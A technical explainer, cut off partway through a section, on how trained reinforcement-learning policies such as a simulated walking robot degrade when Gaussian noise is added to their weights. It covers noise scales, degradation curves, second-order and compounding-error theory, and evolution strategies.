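# Robustness of trained neural-network policies to Gaussian noise in their weights

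## What it means to add Gaussian noise to a trained policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The function is now usually a neural network, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the thousands or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the actions earn high rewards. Adding Gaussian noise to a trained policy means shifting each weight by a small random amount drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. This produces a second network with the same architecture, which may act almost exactly like the original or be unable to do the task at all. Much of the research on the subject concerns how large the noise has to be before the policy fails, and why some noisy copies fail while others don't.

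People add such noise for largely unrelated reasons. During training, it makes an agent try new behaviour, as in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017). After training, it tests robustness, partly because the deployed network often differs slightly from the trained one. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of language-model agents, which operators prune or compress to save money, or run at a different numerical precision. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) uses weight noise to weaken a language model on purpose, reducing its capacity gradually as a rough analogue of noisy processing in a human brain. Engineers who run networks on analogue chips, which store each weight imprecisely, use Gaussian noise as a convenient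 approximation of the hardware's errors.

### A walking robot and its return

Gymnasium's *Walker2D*, a standard test task, includes everything the later definitions refer to. It simulates a robot that moves in a vertical plane and has a torso and two legs, made up of seven body parts joined by six hinges. Every 0.008 simulated seconds, the policy receives 17 numbers that give the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and the corresponding velocities. It outputs six numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each hinge.

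After each of these steps, the simulator gives the robot a reward of one point for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a small penalty for large torques (at most 0.006 per step). An episode, or one run from start to finish, lasts 1,000 steps (eight seconds) unless the robot falls first. In practice, a fall means that the torso drops below 0.8 metres or tilts by more than one radian.

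The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. A robot that walks at 3 metres per second for the whole episode collects about 4,000. One that stands still throughout collects about 1,000, and one that starts at full speed but falls after 50 steps collects no more than about 200. The return therefore depends heavily on staying upright, and a policy that walks badly can outscore one that walks well and then falls.

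The return varies from run to run even when the policy is fixed, because each episode starts from a slightly different position. Its expected value is J(θ), where θ is the list of all the weights. Many papers discount later rewards when they define the return. Plappert and colleagues do so in their theory but report undiscounted sums in their experiments.

In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units for a simulated humanoid, so θ contained about 167,000 weights. The same design would need about 72,000 for the two-legged walker. These networks are tiny by the standards of language models, but each weight still gets its own random shift.

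### One draw for the whole episode

The perturbed policy has the weights

θ + σε

where ε is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each weight, and σ is the noise scale, the standard deviation of the shift. With σ = 0.02, about two thirds of the weights move by less than 0.02 and about one in twenty by more than 0.04. One sample of the whole list ε is a noise draw. A second draw at the same σ gives a different perturbed policy, which may do much better or much worse.

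Weight noise is distinctive because the draw stays fixed while the policy acts. Plappert and colleagues sample ε at the start of an episode and keep it until the end, so a deterministic policy takes the same altered action whenever it receives the same observation during that episode. For example, if a draw weakens the torque at the left hip whenever the torso leans forward, the torque will be too weak at every stride. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020) traces the idea to a 2008 paper by Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber, in which a random function of the state adds the same offset to the action at every visit to that state within an episode. *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (2017) likewise notes that one change to a neural network's weights can alter behaviour in a consistent and possibly very complicated way over many steps.

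The same draw of noise can also last longer than an episode. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026), which trains language models, includes a method that uses the same draw for every prompt in a batch, and acknowledges that this could go badly if that draw performs poorly. A policy that is perturbed once and then deployed keeps the same draw permanently.

### Noise in the actions, noise in the observations, and adversaries

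Most noise experiments in reinforcement learning add noise to a policy's actions or observations rather than its weights. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes typical versions of both tests. For action noise, the experimenter adds a Gaussian random number to the action chosen by the trained policy, clips the sum to the range from −1 to 1, and sends it to the simulator. For observation noise, the experimenter adds the random number to the policy's input instead. Experimenters usually draw fresh noise at each step, so many of the errors cancel over a thousand steps: a torque that is too strong now may be too weak a moment later. Errors from a single draw of weight noise don't cancel in this way, because although they vary from state to state, the same error recurs whenever the policy returns to the same state.

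Correlated action noise, where each step's error stays close to the last one, lies somewhere in between. But as Plappert and colleagues note, it does not depend on the agent's state.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes observation noise, which changes what the policy receives in a given state, from action noise, which in effect changes how the environment responds to the policy's choice. In its results for HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, performance fell further under both kinds of noise as the standard deviation rose from 0.10 to 0.15. The paper also warns that robustness to one tested change does not ensure robustness to another. That warning should apply to weight noise too, so good results under observation noise are only weak evidence that a policy will tolerate noise in its weights.

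The distinction matters when someone wants a weaker agent, because several well-known methods for weakening agents do not use Gaussian weight noise. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) degrades a policy by mixing in random actions. *AWLS* (2026) adds drifting noise to the actions of an expert robot-hand controller until its success rate falls from near 100% to below 20%. The paper describes this as imitating clumsy execution, not poor strategy. In *AlphaDDA* (2021), Fujita wanted a superhuman board-game program that people could enjoy playing against. According to *Minibal* (2026), one version of it uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and adjusts how many are switched off during play according to how the game is going.

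An adversarial perturbation is chosen deliberately rather than drawn at random. The attacker computes which small change to the weights would do the most damage, usually from gradients, and applies it. *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports three such attacks on trained policies. The return on Walker2D fell from roughly 2,000 to 500 once the attack strength reached 1.0, while HalfCheetah, which started near 2,500, still earned around 1,500 at strength 2.0. These strengths cannot be converted to values of σ. An attack measures something close to the worst case, whereas Gaussian noise shows the typical effect, so a policy can tolerate Gaussian noise well and still do terribly under attack.

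### Absolute and relative noise

The formula θ + σε adds absolute noise, which uses the same σ for every weight. Relative noise scales either with each weight, so that w becomes w(1 + σε), or with the typical size of the weights in the same layer. Absolute noise with σ = 0.02 typically moves a weight of 0.5 by 4% of its value and a weight of 0.01 by 200%, which will often flip the smaller weight's sign. Relative noise with σ = 0.02, applied weight by weight, typically moves both by about 2% and leaves a weight of exactly zero unchanged.

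Neither relative nor absolute noise is the correct choice. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* prefers relative noise on the grounds that it preserves the statistical structure of the weights and can be increased smoothly. Absolute noise is simpler, and the exploration literature and much of the theory assume it. The σ values for the two kinds of noise are not comparable. Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, apply relative noise with σ from 0 to 0.5 to part of the controller of a simulated rat. An absolute σ of 0.5 would swamp most of the weights in an ordinary network, but a relative σ of 0.5 changes the sign of only about one weight in forty.

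Even two absolute noise scales are hard to compare if they apply to different networks. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) added absolute noise to all the weights of five image classifiers, at eight scales, and recorded the smallest scale that reduced accuracy by at least ten percentage points. That scale was 0.001 for ResNet-50, 0.01 for ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, and 0.02 for EffNet-B0. These are classifiers, not policies, and the experiment used a single random seed, so the exact values deserve little trust, but chance is unlikely to explain a twentyfold spread. Weight noise is also hard to interpret, since an engineer can judge the size of a torque error of 0.1 but not of a weight error of 0.1. OpenAI's *Better exploration with parameter noise* (2017), a plain-language companion to the paper by Plappert and colleagues, lists the choice of scale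 among the main practical difficulties.

Which weights receive the noise also matters. OpenAI reports that layers differ in their sensitivity, and it normalised the signals between layers so that one σ could be used for all of them. Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, perturbed only the early, convolutional layers, which process the image, because the later layers differed between the agents being compared. This makes the comparison fairer but doesn't test the layers nearest to the action. Bhattasali and colleagues added noise only to the module that generates the walking rhythm. They had set its weights by hand and frozen them, so the test concerns the circuit's design more than trained weights.

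### Retained performance, and what a mean can hide

Raw returns do not compare well across tasks, so it helps to put them on a common scale. Retained performance is

(return of the perturbed policy − return of random play) ÷ (return of the unperturbed policy − return of random play)

If random play earns 20 on the walker and the trained policy earns 4,000, a perturbed policy that earns 2,010 has a retained performance of 0.5. The value can fall below 0 if the perturbed policy does worse than random play, and it occasionally exceeds 1 because the perturbed policy does better than the original. Such et al. use this scale for Atari games. They had to exclude three games from one comparison because at least one algorithm did worse than random play before they added any noise, which makes the ratio meaningless.

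The degradation curve plots mean retained performance against σ. Related curves exist for other kinds of noise. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* found that with random actions, performance declined nearly steadily until the policy was no better than random. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) shows why one should measure the shape of the decline. Under the earlier method's assumptions, a policy with 1% noise could receive the same estimated reward as a policy with 50%.

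A perturbed policy is non-functional if its return falls below a stated threshold, often one close to the return of random play. A retained performance of 0.1 would be a reasonable threshold, though it is a convention, and a count of non-functional policies means little unless the threshold is given.

The degradation curve is an average over draws, and this is its main weakness. Here are two invented sets of ten draws, at the same σ, for two different policies:

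| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Policy B | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

Every perturbed copy of policy A works about half as well as the original. Half the copies of policy B work almost as well as the original, and the other half fail at any sensible threshold. The two policies share a point on a degradation curve and have the same median, 0.50, but the standard deviation is about 0.02 for A and 0.48 for B. Only A's copies would suit someone who wants a sparring partner of middling strength.

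Policy B also needs far more draws than policy A. If each noisy copy of B has an even chance of breaking, the mean of ten draws will be near 0.3 or lower, or near 0.7 or higher, about one time in three. Ten draws is a common number. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026), for example, averages over ten at each of 17 noise scales for an image classifier. Ten draws is plenty for a network like A, but for one like B it would leave a ragged curve with bumps that are easy to mistake for real features of the policy.

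Lehman and colleagues avoid the problem by defining robustness as the whole distribution of performance around a solution. Wang and colleagues condense this distribution into a probability and call a policy robust if only a small share of perturbations push its return more than a set margin below the average perturbed return. With a margin of 0.1 and an allowed share of 10%, A passes and B fails, because half of B's copies fall short of the average by nearly 0.5. A policy whose every copy scored zero would also pass, because the definition compares the copies with their own average and not with the original policy. The share of copies near the average is therefore informative only when the average is also reported.

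## What theory predicts for actions and returns

Weight noise changes the signals inside the network, which change the actions, which change the states the robot reaches next. Elementary statistics is enough to predict the effect on the signals. The effect on the states is much harder to predict because a small error can die out or grow during the episode, and most of the theory is about which happens.

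### From the weights to the actions

A layer of a neural network computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs. If every weight gets its own Gaussian noise, the error in one output is

σ(ε₁x₁ + ε₂x₂ + … + εₙxₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the inputs. A sum of independent Gaussian numbers is itself Gaussian, and the variances add. The error therefore has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ = √(x₁² + … + xₙ²) is the length of the input vector. For 256 inputs of typical size 1, the length is 16, so σ = 0.01 produces an error of about 0.16.

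Designers usually start a layer of this width with weights of around 1/16, or 0.06, so that the outputs are about as large as the inputs. Noise with σ = 0.01 is 16% of such a weight and produces an error of 16% of a typical output. With 1,024 inputs and weights of around 1/32, the same σ would produce an error of 32%. Wider networks are therefore more sensitive to a given absolute σ if their weights shrink with width in the usual way.

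The formula also implies that, in two states with inputs x and y, the errors in the same output have a correlation equal to the cosine of the angle between the inputs. The errors are therefore uncorrelated when the inputs are perpendicular and nearly identical when the inputs are nearly identical. This is why a walking robot, whose inputs are similar from one stride to the next, repeats its mistakes.

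In a deeper network, each layer adds its own error and passes on the errors from the layers before it. The walker's network has 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and six outputs. Suppose that all its signals have a typical size of 1 and that each layer passes on incoming errors at their original size. At σ = 0.01, the three sets of weights then contribute errors of 0.04, 0.16 and 0.16. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.23. If the later layers amplified incoming errors by 50%, the total would be 0.30. Torques only range from −1 to 1, so either error is substantial. This calculation gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because trained networks will depart from its assumptions: many hidden signals are near zero, and a saturated output barely changes with noise.

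### The length and direction of a noise draw

The noise vector has a length of about σ√d, which is 2.6 for σ = 0.01 and 70,000 weights, roughly the size of the walker's network. The standard deviation of this length between draws is only about 0.007, so all the perturbed copies lie at practically the same distance from the trained weights. If one copy works and another fails, the difference is due to the direction of the noise.

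Roberts and Tedrake, in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, studied a training method that perturbs the weights and learns from the change in cost. They argued for drawing perturbations from a "shell", so that each has the same length but a random direction. This improved learning in their experiment on a flapping plate with five adjustable parameters. With 70,000 weights, Gaussian noise already has nearly the same length every time.

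A random direction in such a large space is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. Although the noise vector has length 2.6, it typically moves the weights by only 0.01 along any one such direction. An attacker who put the same total length into the most damaging direction would move the weights about 265 times as far along it. Roberts and Tedrake found a related ratio. For small noise and N parameters, the expected squared length of the part of the learning update along the gradient is 3/(N − 1) times that of the remaining part. With 70,000 weights, the ratio is about 0.00004. A ratio this small makes learning from a single random perturbation very inefficient, and it helps explain how a policy can keep working after one.

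### The second-order estimate

If the return changes smoothly with the weights, a Taylor expansion approximates it near the trained policy:

J(θ + σε) ≈ J(θ) + σ g·ε + (σ²/2) εᵀHε

Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes of J with respect to each weight, and H is the Hessian, the d × d table of second derivatives, which describes how the return curves. To get the mean over draws, note that each entry of ε averages to zero, so the gradient term vanishes. In the last term, products of two different entries also average to zero, while the square of each entry averages to one. Only the diagonal of H survives, and the sum of its diagonal is called the trace:

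mean change in return ≈ (σ²/2) × trace(H)

A well-trained policy sits near a peak of the return landscape, so the trace of the Hessian is normally negative and noise lowers the mean return. Doubling σ quadruples this drop. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses the same expansion for the loss of a supervised network and treats the trace as one of two typical Hessian-based measures of flatness, along with the curvature in the sharpest direction.

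Suppose that the walker earns 4,000 and that the trace is −2 million (an invented figure). Noise of 0.01 then lowers the return by 100 points on average, noise of 0.02 by 400, and noise of 0.04 by 1,600. At 0.08 the estimated loss is 6,400, which would put the return far below that of random play, so the formula must no longer be accurate by then.

The estimate applies even if training stops short of the exact peak, because the gradient term averages to zero at any point. The gradient still adds variation between draws, with a standard deviation of σ‖g‖. Curvature also adds variation, depending on how many directions share it. If m directions are equally curved and the rest are flat, the standard deviation of the curvature loss is √(2/m) times its mean. With m = 1,000 that is about 4%, so every copy loses nearly the same amount, as with policy A in the invented table earlier. With m = 1 it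 is 141%, so most copies lose little and a few lose a lot. Even m = 1 does not produce two separate clusters like those of policy B, which are a sign that the quadratic approximation has failed.

### Where the estimate fails

The most common reason for failure is that σ is too large. Roberts and Tedrake point out that the higher-order terms of the expansion limit how large the noise can be while a sample still reflects the local gradient. This limit differs between policies and has no general formula.

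Discrete actions cause a different problem for the Hessian-based estimate. An Atari agent that presses the button with the highest score keeps pressing the same buttons until the noise is large enough to swap the top two scores. If the game is deterministic and always starts in the same position, the return is therefore piecewise constant in the weights. The Hessian is zero almost everywhere, so the estimate predicts no loss at any σ, which is wrong once the noise is large enough to change the return. Random starting positions smooth out the jumps in the average return and make the estimate more usable.

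The return can also be rough because the task itself amplifies small differences. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, measure this with the Lyapunov exponent λ, which describes how fast two nearby trajectories separate: after t steps, their distance has grown by a factor of about e^(λt). Discounting shrinks later rewards by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. If λ exceeds −log γ, the trajectories separate faster than the discount can hide it. In that case, the paper only guarantees that

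|J(θ′) − J(θ)| ≤ C‖θ′ − θ‖^α, with α = −log γ / λ

for some constant C. Because α is below 1, the return may have no gradient at all, let alone a Hessian. For example, if γ = 0.99 and trajectories double their distance every ten steps, α is about 0.15, and halving the noise reduces the bound by only 10%.

This result applies to episodes that never end. Wang, Herbert and Gao also state that the return is smooth if the episode is finite and the dynamics are differentiable. Even then, the quadratic estimate might hold only for extremely small σ, because with the same doubling time an error could in principle grow by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ over 1,000 steps. The smoothness result also may not apply to the walker, whose dynamics include abrupt contacts with the ground and a rule that ends the episode after a fall.

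Averaging the return over noise draws hides much of its roughness as a function of the weights. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) proves that averaging a bounded function over Gaussian noise produces a function with limited slope, even if the original is jagged. The paper applies this result to noise in the actions, but the same mathematics holds for weights. If the absolute return never exceeds M and the noise has standard deviation σ, the mean return of the noisy copies has a slope of at most M/σ with respect to the central weights. Averaging also smooths the curve of return against noise level, so a smooth curve is not evidence that individual policies degrade smoothly.

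### Why the same σ means different things in different networks

The trace in the second-order estimate depends on the network's particular weights as well as on the function they compute. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by a positive number c also multiplies its output by c. One can therefore multiply all the weights and biases that feed a hidden ReLU layer by c and divide the weights that leave it by c without changing the function the network computes.

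Absolute noise affects the two networks differently. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1, so that an input of 1 gives an output of 1. With σ = 0.1, the noise in each weight contributes an error of about 0.1, for a total of about 0.14. With c = 10, the weights become 10 and 0.1. Noise in the incoming weight now contributes only 0.01, because the outgoing weight shrinks it, but noise in the outgoing weight multiplies a signal of 10 and contributes 1.0. The total error is about seven times as large, even though the two networks produce the same outputs without noise.

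Dinh and colleagues showed that this rescaling shrinks second derivatives within the first layer by a factor of c² and increases those within the next layer by the same factor, so it can make almost any minimum of the loss look arbitrarily sharp. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for the trace, which goes to infinity as any rescaling factor goes to zero or infinity. Both papers are about supervised learning, but the argument applies to any score that depends only on the function the network computes, including the return.

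Milder versions of this rescaling are common, although it seems that nobody rescales layers like this in practice and that training from standard starting weights is unlikely to produce a tenfold imbalance by itself. If a programmer supplies the height of the torso in centimetres instead of metres, the matching weights need to be a hundred times smaller, and noise with the same σ has a hundred times as much effect through that input. This holds for any type of unit, including the tanh units that many control policies use, which lack the exact ReLU symmetry. Different learning rates or penalties on large weights can also leave two equally good policies with weights of different sizes.

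Raw values of σ therefore cannot be compared between networks, since a policy that tolerates a larger absolute σ may just have larger weights. Relative noise avoids the ReLU problem because it scales with the weights, but it does not avoid every problem of this kind. If one hidden unit is replaced with four identical copies, each with a quarter of the outgoing weight, the network computes the same function. The independent errors in the four copies partly cancel, however, so the same relative noise does half as much damage. Comparing networks at the same average change in actions is safer than comparing them at the same σ, although it does not show how much those changes affect returns.

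### From wrong actions to lost return

How much a wrong action lowers the expected return depends on the state. The standard measure is the advantage A(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a once in state s and then following the original policy, minus the expected return from following the original policy throughout. A torque that is slightly too weak might have an advantage of −0.2 while the robot is upright and −2,000 when it is about to tip over.

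Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact relation between advantages and returns, now known as the performance difference lemma. For an episode of T steps, a form that Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, sets as an exercise, it is

J(perturbed) − J(original) = E[A(s₀, a₀)] + E[A(s₁, a₁)] + … + E[A(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1})]

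where the perturbed policy produces the states and actions, and each advantage also takes into account how many steps remain. To see why it holds, imagine that the perturbed policy controls the robot for the first t steps and the original policy takes over for the rest. Extending the perturbed part by one step changes the expected return by exactly one expected advantage. Extending it from zero steps to T adds up all the advantages and gives the full difference between the two policies. There is no approximation, and the policies need not be similar.

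If each action of a noisy walker has an advantage of −0.2, the total loss over 1,000 steps is 200 points, or 5% of its return. But the formula uses the states that the perturbed policy visits, so if the weak torques gradually tilt the robot, it ends up in postures where the advantages are far worse. Advantages that are small on average in the states one policy visits may be large in the states another visits, which Kakade and Langford call a "measure mismatch".

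An experimenter can record the original policy's observations, feed them to the perturbed network and compare the two networks' actions without running the simulator again. The comparison is accurate for those observations, but a robot running the perturbed network may soon encounter different ones.

### How errors compound

Research on imitation learning deals with the same problem, because an imperfect imitator of an expert also drifts into unfamiliar states. Its results apply here if we treat the original policy as the expert and the perturbed policy as the imitator.

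*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the damage from an imitator's mistakes can grow with the square of the episode length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the bound. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the imitator chooses a different action from the expert with probability p in the states the expert visits, then over T steps the imitator's expected total penalty is at most T²p higher than the expert's. Roughly, this is because the chance of making at least one mistake is at most Tp, and that mistake can ruin up to T steps. With T = 1,000 and p = 0.00001, the expected extra penalty is at most 10. With p = 0.001, the bound gives no guarantee because it equals 1,000, the highest total penalty possible.

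The loss in return grows quadratically in some problems but more slowly in others. Ross and colleagues also prove that the loss is at most uTp, where u is the most that a single wrong action can reduce the return if the expert then takes over, and p is now measured on the states that the imitator visits. If the original policy can recover from any wrong action with a loss of about 5, then p = 0.001 over 1,000 steps gives a total loss of at most about 5.

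Neither bound is useful for torques. Weight noise changes practically every continuous action a little, so p is 1. Maran and colleagues replace p with the average distance between the two policies' actions. Their bound is that distance times L/(1 − γ), where L is the steepest slope of the imitator's value function, which maps each state and action to the expected return from there. But L can be infinite. The standard condition that keeps it finite is

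γ × L_p × (1 + L_π) < 1

where L_p is the most that a difference in state or action can grow in one step, and L_π is how strongly the policy reacts to a change in state. With γ = 0.99, the product of the other two factors has to stay below about 1.01, which leaves little room for a controller that reacts to what it observes. The authors themselves call the condition very demanding and often unrealistic. If it fails, their general bound uses the action error raised to a power below 1, much like the result of Wang, Herbert and Gao.

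In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct tasks in which the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, yet the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, up to a cap. That is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) reports, in its survey of earlier work, that compounding error looks fairly benign with discrete actions, but that with continuous actions no change to the learning procedure can rule out exponential growth.

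These tasks are worst cases for a learner that doesn't know the dynamics, so they don't imply that random weight noise will typically cause exponential errors. A positive result in the same paper is more informative for weight noise. If the perturbed policy still stabilises the system, so that the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a factor ρ < 1 per step, the extra cost is at most

C(2 + L_π)/(1 − ρ) × the sum of the action errors

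where C is a constant of the system. With C = 1, L_π = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the multiplier is 40, however long the episode lasts. Everything then depends on whether stability survives the noise, and it doesn't have to. Simchowitz and colleagues also give two systems, each with a controller that stabilises it, for which swapping the controllers makes both unstable.

A few simulations support the distinction between errors that persist and errors that cancel. On one of their difficult systems, Simchowitz and colleagues compared learned imitators with purely random control inputs. The random inputs caused larger errors at first, but those errors did not accumulate, and random control eventually did better than every learned policy. Maran and colleagues added fresh Gaussian noise to the actions of nine trained agents (three algorithms on each of three tasks). For at least seven of the agents, the return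 did not drop much even when the noise's standard deviation approached half the range of allowed actions. They attribute this to the noise being independent, which keeps its effect from accumulating over the episode. Weight noise lacks that independence, so the result shouldn't be assumed to hold for it.

The table shows which of the assumptions hold for a single draw of weight noise that stays fixed throughout the episode.

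| Result | Main assumption | Does a fixed weight perturbation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Performance difference lemma | The policy depends only on the current state | Yes, for each draw separately |
| T²p bound (Ross and Bagnell) | Actions rarely differ at all | Sometimes for discrete actions; not for continuous ones |
| Action-distance bound (Maran and colleagues) | The value function has limited slope | Usually unknown; falls and collisions can break it |
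| Noise-injection bound (Maran and colleagues) | Fresh, independent noise at every step | No |
| Stability bound (Simchowitz and colleagues) | The perturbed policy stabilises the system | It depends on the draw |

One has to apply the lemma to each noisy copy separately, that is, to each draw of the noise, and average the returns afterwards. Averaged over many draws, the copies do not behave like one policy that picks random actions, because the errors early in an episode help predict later ones.

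### A controller with one weight

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show how a small change in a weight can have an abrupt effect. Let the state x be the distance from a target. Without control it grows by 20% per step, and the controller subtracts kx, where k is its only weight:

x′ = 1.2x − kx = (1.2 − k)x

The state shrinks towards zero if the factor 1.2 − k is between −1 and 1, which means k must be between 0.2 and 2.2. We then add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.05 to k and hold it fixed.

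With k = 0.25, the factor is 0.95 and the system is stable. A draw more than 1 standard deviation below the mean pushes k below 0.2 and makes the system unstable, which happens about 16% of the time. With k = 0.5, instability requires a draw more than 6 standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of about one in a billion. This difference is hard to see from the controllers' performance without noise, because both keep the state near the target.

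The next table follows the controller with k = 0.25 from a starting distance of 1.

| Draw (in standard deviations) | Perturbed k | Factor per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.006 |
| −0.5 | 0.225 | 0.975 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1.5 | 0.175 | 1.025 | 12 |
| −2 | 0.15 | 1.05 | 130 |

The final distance in this table is a smooth function of k. At a distance of 1, the control signal of the worst copy differs from the original's by only 0.1, but repeated multiplication turns small differences in k into very large differences in outcome.

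When an episode can end early in failure, most noisy copies of the controller do either perfectly or quite badly, as with policy B. Suppose that the controller earns one point per step, and that the episode ends after 1,000 steps or once the distance exceeds 10. About 85% of the noisy copies earn the full 1,000 points, and only about 1% fail between steps 500 and 1,000. The copy in the last row of the table fails after about 47 steps.

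The second-order estimate is useless here. The return is exactly 1,000 for k near 0.25, so its slope and curvature are both zero and the estimate predicts no loss. But 2% of copies are unstable at σ = 0.025, 16% at 0.05 and 31% at 0.1.

Fewer copies fail in shorter episodes, because mildly unstable copies take time to fail. About 7% exceed a distance of 10 within 100 steps, compared with 15% within 1,000. If the experimenter redraws the noise at every step, almost no copies fail, because the factor then fluctuates around 0.95 and the occasional growth over 100 steps is far too small to offset the shrinkage.

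In a neural network, the slope of the actions with respect to the state plays the role of k. To a first approximation, the noise in this slope has a standard deviation of σ times the length of the slope's gradient with respect to the weights. If that length is 5, weight noise of 0.01 has the same effect as the noise of 0.05 on k. A walking robot has many such slopes, and they change with its posture, so its limits of stability are far harder to find than the 0.2 in this example.

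### Predictions that experiments can test

For small noise and a smooth task, the loss in mean return should be proportional to σ², which is a straight line with a slope of 2 on a log-log plot. If the loss instead comes from copies that cross a boundary into failure, it should stay near zero for a while and then rise much faster than σ². If that boundary is roughly flat and lies at a distance m from the trained weights, the share of failing copies is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −m/σ. A failure rate of 2.3% at σ = 0.025 implies m = 0.05, which predicts a rate of 16% at σ = 0.05. This formula never exceeds 50%, so it cannot hold when the noise is large enough to make nearly every copy fail.

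Varying the episode length is another test of the theory. As long as the perturbed policies remain stable, the loss in return should grow at most in proportion to the number of steps. If some are unstable, longer episodes should cause failures in policies that did well in shorter ones. An experimenter can also compare fixed noise with noise redrawn at every step, using the same σ. Fixed noise should do more damage wherever the errors from redrawn noise would cancel, and the gap should be widest for policies close to a limit of stability. The sudden failures in trained policies described in a later section are the natural place to look for this gap.

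The rescaling argument is the easiest to check, by rescaling two layers of a trained ReLU policy, confirming that its return hasn't changed, and measuring the degradation curve again. The curve should change under absolute noise but not under relative noise. If rescaling would overturn a claim that one training method produces flatter policies, that claim is partly about the size of the weights. The same caution applies to the theorem linking flat reward to robustness, which is discussed with the training experiments.

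Theory gives the form of these relations but hardly any of the numbers for a particular trained network. One can estimate the trace by adding noise to the weights, measuring the mean return and multiplying the change by 2/σ², but the trace was meant to predict the result of that same experiment. The estimate saves work only if the quadratic relation holds at other noise scales, which returns at one scale cannot confirm. The slopes and stability constants in the bounds are usually unknown for a simulated robot, and worst-case values would often make the bounds too loose to use. The unperturbed return also does not show how far the policy is from failure, since the controllers with k = 0.25 and k = 0.5 both earn 1,000 points.

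## Experiments that compare trained policies as the noise grows

The numbers that theory leaves open have to be measured. The direct test is to add increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the weights of trained policies and record the returns. Researchers have rarely done this for policies from several training methods. Experiments from 2017 and 2018 gave conflicting results about which methods produce policies that tolerate noise. A larger experiment from October 2026 supports the 2017 result for small networks, but much less clearly for bigger ones.

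### Why evolution strategies should find tolerant weights

Evolution strategies (ES) train a policy by adding noise to its weights. The version that Salimans and colleagues published in 2017 keeps one central set of weights, θ. In each round, it makes many noisy copies θ + σε, each with its own random draw of ε, runs every copy in the task, and multiplies each draw by its copy's score. The sum gives the direction in which θ moves. The noise scale σ stays fixed throughout training.

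Lehman and colleagues pointed out that this procedure doesn't climb the return J(θ) itself. It climbs the average return of the noisy copies:

J_σ(θ) = E[J(θ + σε)]

For small σ, this average is roughly J(θ) + (σ²/2) × trace(H) to second order, so at a sharp peak it is well below the return of the unperturbed weights. Suppose one set of weights has a return of 4,000 and a trace of −10 million, and another has a return of 3,800 and a trace of −2 million (invented figures). At σ = 0.02 their noisy copies average 2,000 and 3,400, so the lower, flatter peak scores better under ES. At σ = 0.002 the averages are 3,980 and 3,796, so the higher peak scores better.

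To make the effect visible, Lehman and colleagues ran ES on invented landscapes with only two weights. They compared it with finite differences, a method that estimates the slope at a single point from tiny changes to the weights.

One landscape is a hill with a small hole at its summit, where the score is zero. With σ = 0.16, ES settled in the middle of the hole because most of the noisy copies landed on the high ground around it. The central weights, which an engineer would normally deploy, therefore had the lowest score in the area. With σ = 0.04, the copies stayed clear of the hole, and with σ = 0.002, they sat at its edge, much as finite differences did.

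On another landscape, the score rises along a ridge that gets steadily thinner. ES with σ = 0.12 stopped early because too many copies would have fallen off the sides further along. ES with smaller values of σ got further and finite differences reached the end, so the methods that tolerated less noise scored higher.

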